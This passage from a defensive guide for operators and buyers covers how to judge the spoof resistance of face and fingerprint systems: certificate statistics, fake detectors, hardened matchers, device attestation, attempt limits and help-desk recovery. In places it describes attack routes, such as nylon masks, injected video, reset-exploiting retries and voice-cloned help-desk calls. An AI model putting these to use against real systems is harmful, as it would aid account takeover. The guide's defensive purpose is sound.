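| Expert attacks (FIDO) | A determined intruder may use a custom mask or a detailed model of a finger | An evaluation by testers with expert skill and time |
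| Abstract patterns (Google) | A pattern need not look like the owner to match | A test with crafted inputs |
| Injected video | Nothing false appears in front of the camera | An evaluation under CEN/TS 18099 |
| Copies made with the owner's help (FIDO) | An employee may lend a colleague a copy of a finger to clock in | Fakes made from willing volunteers |
| Twins and children (FIDO) | Relatives can look alike, and children use phones too | A separate test with lookalikes |
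| Avoidance | The acceptance rate counts only successful impersonation | A test of how often disguised people escape a search |
| A fake of one trait with the attacker's own second trait (FIDO) | A system that combines face and voice may accept one good fake | Attacks on each trait separately |

Test conditions can also differ from those at the installation. FIDO recommends that laboratories switch off the limit on failed attempts because they need to make thousands, so the certificate gives no evidence that the limit works. Google warns that results from idealised conditions or different hardware can be inaccurate. A door reader can perform differently in bright sun than in a laboratory, so the operator should repeat at least a small part of the test on site.

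Fifteen volunteers are also too few to show whether some groups are easier to impersonate. The Android Open Source Project notes that face systems often perform substantially worse for some groups of people, and asks testers to try a range of faces when they look for the weakest presentation. FIDO offers an optional check by age, gender and skin tone, but it covers only how often the system refuses people. A buyer serving a large and varied population would have to commission a bigger test.

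Certificates usually record only the test that the product passed. If a product actually accepts 8% of attacks of one type, slightly above FIDO's stricter limit, it has about a 1 in 3 chance of passing the test for that type. With three attempts, it would have about a 70% chance of passing at least once. A buyer can ask the vendor to confirm in writing how many times it took the test and what changed between attempts.

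### Reading a certificate that reports 0%

A vendor's certificate might show that its face check accepted no fakes in 2,100 tries, which is FIDO's full test of 210 fakes with ten tries each. If the tries were independent, the average acceptance rate across all 14 species of fake is probably below 0.15%. But an attacker will use one species, and each species was tried only 150 times, so its true rate could be near 2%. If some people are always vulnerable, the upper limit is again 18% of people for any one species.

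The buyer should then ask the vendor for the full report, because under FIDO's rules the laboratory may not give it to anyone except the vendor and FIDO. These questions show how much the zero is worth:

1. Which species did the laboratory use? A zero on printed photos says nothing about masks.
2. Did it show that the fakes would match with detection off? If not, the matcher may have rejected them as poor likenesses.
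3. How many tries ended without any response? If a system does not recognise a material at all, FIDO lets the laboratory stop after three fakes and record 0%.
4. Is it the rate for the detector alone or for the whole system? A zero for the detector is the stronger result, because the matcher could not have helped.
5. How many real people did the system refuse at the same setting? A detector that rejects everybody also scores 0%.
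6. Which software version and which phones did the laboratory test, and when?

Suppose a competing vendor reports 1%, from 3 acceptances in 300 tries with masks, and includes the number of tries for each person. If the tries were independent, its true rate for masks is probably below 2.6%. The vendor with the perfect score can claim a limit of 2% for each species tested, so the gap between the two limits is much smaller than the gap between 0% and 1%. If the perfect score came from photos and screens alone, the vendor reporting 1% has given the buyer better evidence.

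## Choosing protections and keeping them effective

An operator can learn from a test report which fakes get through, but still has to choose protections. Most protections stop only some attacks. For example, a depth camera does not help against video injected into the system after the camera, and encrypting the link to the camera does not help against a mask.

| Protection | What it stops | Main cost | How its failure shows |
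|---|---|---|---|
| Depth or infrared sensing | Flat photos and screens | A dearer sensor in every device | Only in tests with masks |
| Fake-detection software | Fakes like those in its training data | Refuses some honest users | Refusals rise in new conditions, but missed fakes leave no sign |
| Training the matcher on crafted inputs | The kinds of alteration used in training | Days of computing for each model | Only when a tester attacks the new model |
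| Random challenges | Old recordings | Time, and some people cannot follow the instructions | A live face swap glitches, if someone is watching |
| Protected path from sensor to decision | Media injected along the way | Compatible sensors and careful handling of keys | Missing or invalid signatures, unless the attacker has the key |
| Device attestation | Software that imitates a phone or camera | Excludes some older devices | One device turns up behind many accounts |
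| Attempt limits | Repeated tries against one person | Locks out some owners | A few failures on each of many accounts |
| Second factor | An attacker who has only a fake | Lost cards and phones | The owner reports a theft |
| Human supervisor | Odd objects and behaviour | Wages and training | Staff miss a staged attempt |

Failures are hardest to notice when a fake gets past a detector or a hardened matcher, so those protections need regular testing and a second protection that fails in a different way. A control-room door can combine a good sensor with a card and a guard because the plant owns the equipment. In remote account opening, the bank does not own the camera, so protecting the path from the camera to the bank's server matters much more.

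### Sensing hardware and fake-detection software

A depth camera stops flat photos, and an infrared camera can pick up differences between skin and other materials that an ordinary camera misses. Masks are harder to detect. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) examines thin elastic masks printed with a victim's face. These masks take the shape of the wearer's face, so a depth check alone would probably accept them. *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image* (Raha and Chae, 2025) reviews older work in which a 3D mask detector had an error of 1.27% with depth images and 0.95% with colour images, so depth gave no advantage there.

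Manasa and colleagues note that cost and complexity limit the use of 3D cameras and of cameras that record many wavelengths. These limits matter little when equipping a single door, but a bank has to accept the phones its customers already own, so most remote checks depend on software.

A detector learns whatever separates the fakes from the real faces in its training data, and the next attacker's fake may lack that feature. Raha and Chae trained their detector to use the background as well as the face, because a printed photo usually shows some paper around the face. They report an error of 2.7% on their own recordings of 60 people, made indoors with one model of tablet. The background would not help detect an intruder in a good mask, because it would look ordinary.

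Researchers test for this weakness by running detectors on image collections that were not in the training data. They usually report the average of two rates, the share of fakes accepted and the share of real people refused. A contest entry described in *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) had an error of 2.1% on the contest's own data. Detectors trained on three standard collections and tested on a fourth do somewhat worse, with average errors of 3.7% in *DBCF* (2026) and 5.4% in *DIME* (2026). In *DIME*, general-purpose image models had errors of about 15% to 17% on the same test.

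Those four standard collections contain photos and screens but no 3D masks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intuition to Investigation*, trained five detectors on one large collection and tested them on 11 others, including several of masks. The best detector's error averaged 7.5%, and the others averaged between 11% and 24%. The best made no errors on one collection of photos and screens, but its error on high-quality masks was 18%. The weakest had an error of 3% on the same photos and screens but 49% on another set of masks, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

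Computer-made fakes are not yet a good substitute for real ones in training. In *DINOFAS* (2026), a detector trained only on synthetic images had an average error of 21.4% on four real collections, though it beat earlier methods that used such data. Combining detectors that look for different evidence seems to help more. In *DBCF*, one half of the detector used alone had an error of 2.7% on one unfamiliar collection and 17.1% on another, while the two halves together stayed below 5% on all four.

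These are research models, and several commercial products stopped every attack in the US government tests described earlier. But *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of phone systems, lists defences against unseen and AI-generated fakes among the field's main challenges. A buyer should ask the vendor for results on types of fake the detector was not trained on, including both the worst and the average result.

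### Training the matcher on crafted inputs

To make a matcher harder to evade, a training program alters a photograph until the matcher no longer recognises the person, then adjusts the matcher until it does, and repeats this many thousands of times. The matcher learns to ignore the kind of change the program makes but is not trained to ignore other kinds, so it gains least against attacks it has not seen. Kilany and Mahfouz reach the same conclusion in their survey of defences for face verification.

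Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *StyleAT* with an attack that uses an image generator to change someone's apparent age, pose or lighting until the matcher fails to recognise them. They then trained matchers on a quick, weak version of the attack. The table shows how often one model still recognised the right person under the strongest version of each attack. The middle row shows an older defence that trains on small patterned patches.

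| Training | Unaltered photos | Generator edits | Edits from a different generator | Generator edits, second photo collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 34.6% |
| On patches | 99.1% | 35.4% | 42.6% | 28.9% |
| On generator edits | 99.5% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 35.3% |

Training on patches did not help against the generator edits. The four-point drop in the first collection could be due to chance, since the test used only 216 pairs of photographs. Training on the edits themselves helped in the first collection but gained less than a point in the second. The benefit also carried over to the different generator, which was not used in training, though the hardened model still failed more than half the time. Gains were larger against milder edits. The strongest edits change a face so much that people also struggle to recognise it, so the last three columns are a stress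 test.

The result also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. On another model, hardening raised recognition under the different generator from 38.0% to 88.9% when the attacker had built the edits against the original model, but only to 50.0% when the attacker could work on the hardened one. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 88.9% figure, so the buyer should ask which model the testers attacked.

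Shapira and colleagues needed about four days on eight graphics processors to harden one model, after about nine processor-days of preparation, and repeated the training several times to find good settings. A vendor that updates its matcher every few days could not do this for every update. Software that cleans images before matching takes less computation but is no more dependable. One such program raised recognition by up to 36.6 percentage points against the second generator but lowered it by up to 6 points against the first.

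Rejecting every edited image instead would turn away honest people who use beauty filters. All these experiments concern avoiding a match with digital files, so they matter most for duplicate searches and watchlists. The hardened models also recognise people who have edited their photographs to protect their privacy, which is a drawback if the vendor sells the same matcher for surveillance.

### Adding refusals to accepted fakes

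The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3 has a metric that counts both accepted fakes and refused users, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate, or RIAPAR:

RIAPAR = attack acceptance rate + false rejection rate

The false rejection rate is the share of rightful users whom the whole system turns away. Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* reports the case for RIAPAR from ID R&D, a company that sells spoof detection. The company argues that the older rates describe only the detector, which makes it hard to judge how a complete product will work in practice.

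For example, Manasa and colleagues set one detector, here called A, to miss 5% of the nylon masks, and it then refused 32.6% of real people on average. Another, B, refused 3.0% when set to miss 10%. Suppose each works with a matcher that accepts every mask the detector misses and refuses no real users itself. The last two rows assume a million account applications, of which 10,000 use a mask.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
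|---|---|---|
| Masks accepted | 5% | 10% |
| Real people refused | 32.6% | 3.0% |
| RIAPAR | 37.6% | 13.0% |
| Fraudulent applications accepted | 500 | 1,000 |
| Honest applicants refused | about 323,000 | about 29,000 |

Detector A stops 500 more frauds, but it turns away nearly 600 more honest applicants for each extra fraud it stops. Many of those applicants would go to a rival bank or a slower manual check, and the bank using the detector would soon loosen its setting. Detector A looks twice as safe to a buyer who sees only the first row.

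RIAPAR can also mislead because it weights accepted fakes and refused users equally. A reader that accepts 1% of fakes and refuses 6% of staff scores 7%, while one that accepts 5% and refuses 1% scores 6%. For a pathogen store with a guard at the door, the first reader is better despite its worse score, because the guard can let in the refused staff. A contract should therefore limit the two rates separately. RIAPAR is still a quick way to spot a product that accepts few fakes because it refuses many real users.

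### Protecting the path and proving the device

A video injected behind the camera needs a different defence. In Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood*, Victor Mendez of the identity company Verifyo complains that buyers' checklists cover liveness but never virtual cameras, which are programs that pass off stored or generated video as a live feed.

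When a central server compares faces or fingerprints, Temoshok and colleagues require the service to authenticate the sensor or device before capturing any biometric data. All of that data must then travel over an encrypted channel with both ends authenticated. The service may also tie a person's stored record to particular kinds of sensor, so that a recording made on different equipment is rejected.

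Device attestation can supply that proof. A manufacturer typically builds a secret signing key into the device. When the customer registers the device, it sends the service a signed statement of its maker, security state and type of sensor. The service checks the signature and decides whether to accept the device. A program that imitates a phone has no valid key, so its statement fails the check.

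Many devices owned by the public cannot provide attestation. Temoshok and colleagues recommend it for federal workplaces but advise public services not to turn people away for lacking it. That is fair to customers, but it lets fraudsters choose a device that cannot attest. A bank can send applicants with such devices to a branch, or limit the new account until a letter has reached a confirmed address. Attestation also does not protect against someone who holds a mask up to a genuine phone, so the bank still needs fake detection.

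Mendez would rather stop relying on the camera and check data that an official issuer has signed, such as the contents of a passport chip. A deepfake cannot forge that signature. But the signature proves only that the passport is genuine, and a thief may be holding it. The check still has to link the passport to the person, and remote checks usually do this by face.

### What attempt limits do against a good fake

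Under NIST's sign-in rules, 30-second delays start after five failed attempts in a row, and the biometric is disabled after 50. With fake detection, those limits rise to ten and 100. The table gives the chance that an attacker gets in before each limit, if the attempts are independent.

| Chance of passing on one try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (random stranger) | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
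| 1% (fake against a strong system) | 5% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 7% (fake at the usual limit) | 30% | 52% | 97% | 99.9% |

NIST allows extra tries on systems with fake detection, on the grounds that detection reduces the threat, but the extra tries also help a determined attacker with a good fake. The 30-second delays barely slow such an attacker. Temoshok and colleagues mention elsewhere in the rules that delays can grow to an hour. If the attacker had to wait an hour before each of the last 90 tries, the attack would take nearly four days, and most owners would have reported the phone stolen by then.

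The true chances are lower if the tries are not independent, so these are cautious planning figures. Dividing the tolerable chance of a break-in by the attack acceptance rate gives roughly the number of tries to allow. If an operator can tolerate a 5% chance and fakes pass 1% of the time, it should allow at most five tries. At an acceptance rate of 7%, even one try is too many, so the system needs a second factor.

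These limits count consecutive failures, and the owner's next successful sign-in normally resets the count. Someone who lives with the owner can therefore make four tries every night without triggering a delay. Over 30 nights, or 120 tries, a fake that passes 1% of the time has a 70% chance of working at least once. Counting all failures over a month and showing them to the owner would expose these attempts.

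Limiting attempts per account also does little against an attacker who tries many accounts once each. For enrolment, Temoshok and colleagues recommend checks that can detect this, such as looking for several applications from the same device or an unusual rate of activity.

### Help desks and other ways back in

Every biometric system needs a way in for people it wrongly refuses, and attackers can use it too. AttackCost's *Scattered Spider* summarises an advisory by the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, about a criminal group that targets large companies. Members phoned help desks, posed as employees and persuaded staff to reset passwords and move the second factor to a device the criminals controlled. *Inside the Scattered Spider Playbook* (Imber, 2026) describes how attackers manipulated routine resets at British retailers in a similar way. Imber works for a company that sells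 password security, but the advisory supports the general point.

None of this required a fake face or finger. An attacker who has registered a new phone in the victim's name can enrol his own face on it, and even the most robust face check will then correctly recognise him.

Temoshok and colleagues set stricter rules for recovering an account that normally needs two factors. The customer has to do one of these things:

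- supply two recovery codes obtained in different ways, for example one printed at enrolment and one sent to a registered address
- supply one code and also use a sign-in device that still works
- repeat the original identity check.

The service must also notify the account holder of every recovery. Codes sent by text expire after ten minutes, but the time limit does not help if a criminal has taken over the phone number. The FBI and CISA advisory also describes such takeovers, so the service should send at least one of the two codes another way. The rules let a service design its own recovery method, such as a conversation with an agent, if it documents a risk analysis. This leaves a gap, because an agent who can override every other check after a convincing call is the weakest part of the system.

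Recovery is safer when it does not depend on the agent's judgement of a conversation. The agent can start a recovery, but the software will not finish it without the codes. Staff call back on the number already on file, and the old device gets a warning before the new one starts to work. Staff should give no weight to recognising a colleague's voice, because voices are so cheap to clone. Where people cannot wait, as at a control-room door, a guard who can see the person is safer than a remote agent.

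The same care applies when a person reviews a case that a remote face check has refused. Temoshok and colleagues require services that offer this review after a failed fraud check to give the reviewer a summary of what failed. Without it, a reviewer may mistake a detected deepfake for a customer with a bad camera. Reviewers who compare faces must also pass an assessment every year, and their training must cover relatives and twins. Services need controls against bribery too, because a reviewer can be working with an attacker.

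Operators should test the process for restoring access as they test the sensor. If 20 staged calls to a help desk all fail to gain access, the true success rate of such calls could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit), so one small exercise is not enough.

Some attackers instead pose as the help desk. The Hacker News' *Fake IT Calls Target Executives in Microsoft 365 Data Theft and Extortion* (2026) describes callers who steal the token that keeps an employee signed in. They can then get in without passing a biometric check, so a robustness requirement does not help. Sign-in methods that work only with the genuine website are a better defence.

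### Upkeep after installation

An operator should log every refusal and suspected fake, with the time, the device, the software versions and any use of the fallback. Staff should first review cases where a suspected fake is followed within minutes by a success on the same account, because this may be an owner who has moved out of bad light or an attacker who has found the right angle. NIST's sign-in rules require services to erase biometric samples straight after use, so the log cannot depend on stored samples. For enrolment, Temoshok and colleagues also require a way for people to report that someone has used their identity, which will catch some fakes that the software accepted.

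An empty log may mean that nobody is attacking or that the detector has stopped working. Staff can find out by presenting a known fake every month and checking that it appears in the log.

Any change to the sensor, matcher or fake detector can invalidate earlier test results. A full laboratory test takes weeks, but a short check can catch a large deterioration. For example, if a reader accepted 1% of certain fakes before an update, the operator could make 100 tries with similar fakes afterwards and hold the update back if four or more get through. An unchanged reader would fail this check only about 2% of the time, but a reader that now accepted 5% would fail it about 74% of the time. With 200 tries and a threshold of six or more, the check would catch a rise to 5% about 94% of the time. Some of the fakes should be new each time.

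Newly published attacks call for a faster response. The study of nylon masks appeared in November 2025, and an operator whose product had passed its tests before then could not tell from the certificate whether the product would detect the masks as well as the best detector in the study or as poorly as the worst. On the figures assumed earlier for remote account opening, about 27 fraudulent applications arrive each day and other checks stop four fifths of them. If a new method always beat the face check, about 330 fraudulent accounts would open during a 60-day wait for a retest.

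The operator should act on the day it learns of a credible attack, by allowing fewer tries, limiting what new accounts can do or sending more cases to staff. It can then ask the vendor whether the attack works on the version the operator uses, have a laboratory test it, and search the log for earlier uses. These measures should stay in place until a retest shows that the repair works. They will inconvenience honest customers, so the contract should set a deadline for the vendor's repair.

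Some methods will become too weak to repair, as voice recognition has for most banks. An operator should decide in advance what will trigger a replacement, such as two failed retests or the end of the vendor's updates, and enrol people in the new method while the old one still works reasonably well. Passing the old check must not be enough to register for the new method. If a bank lets callers set up a new security key by passing the voice check, someone with a cloned voice can enrol their own key and keep access to the account even after the bank drops the voice check.
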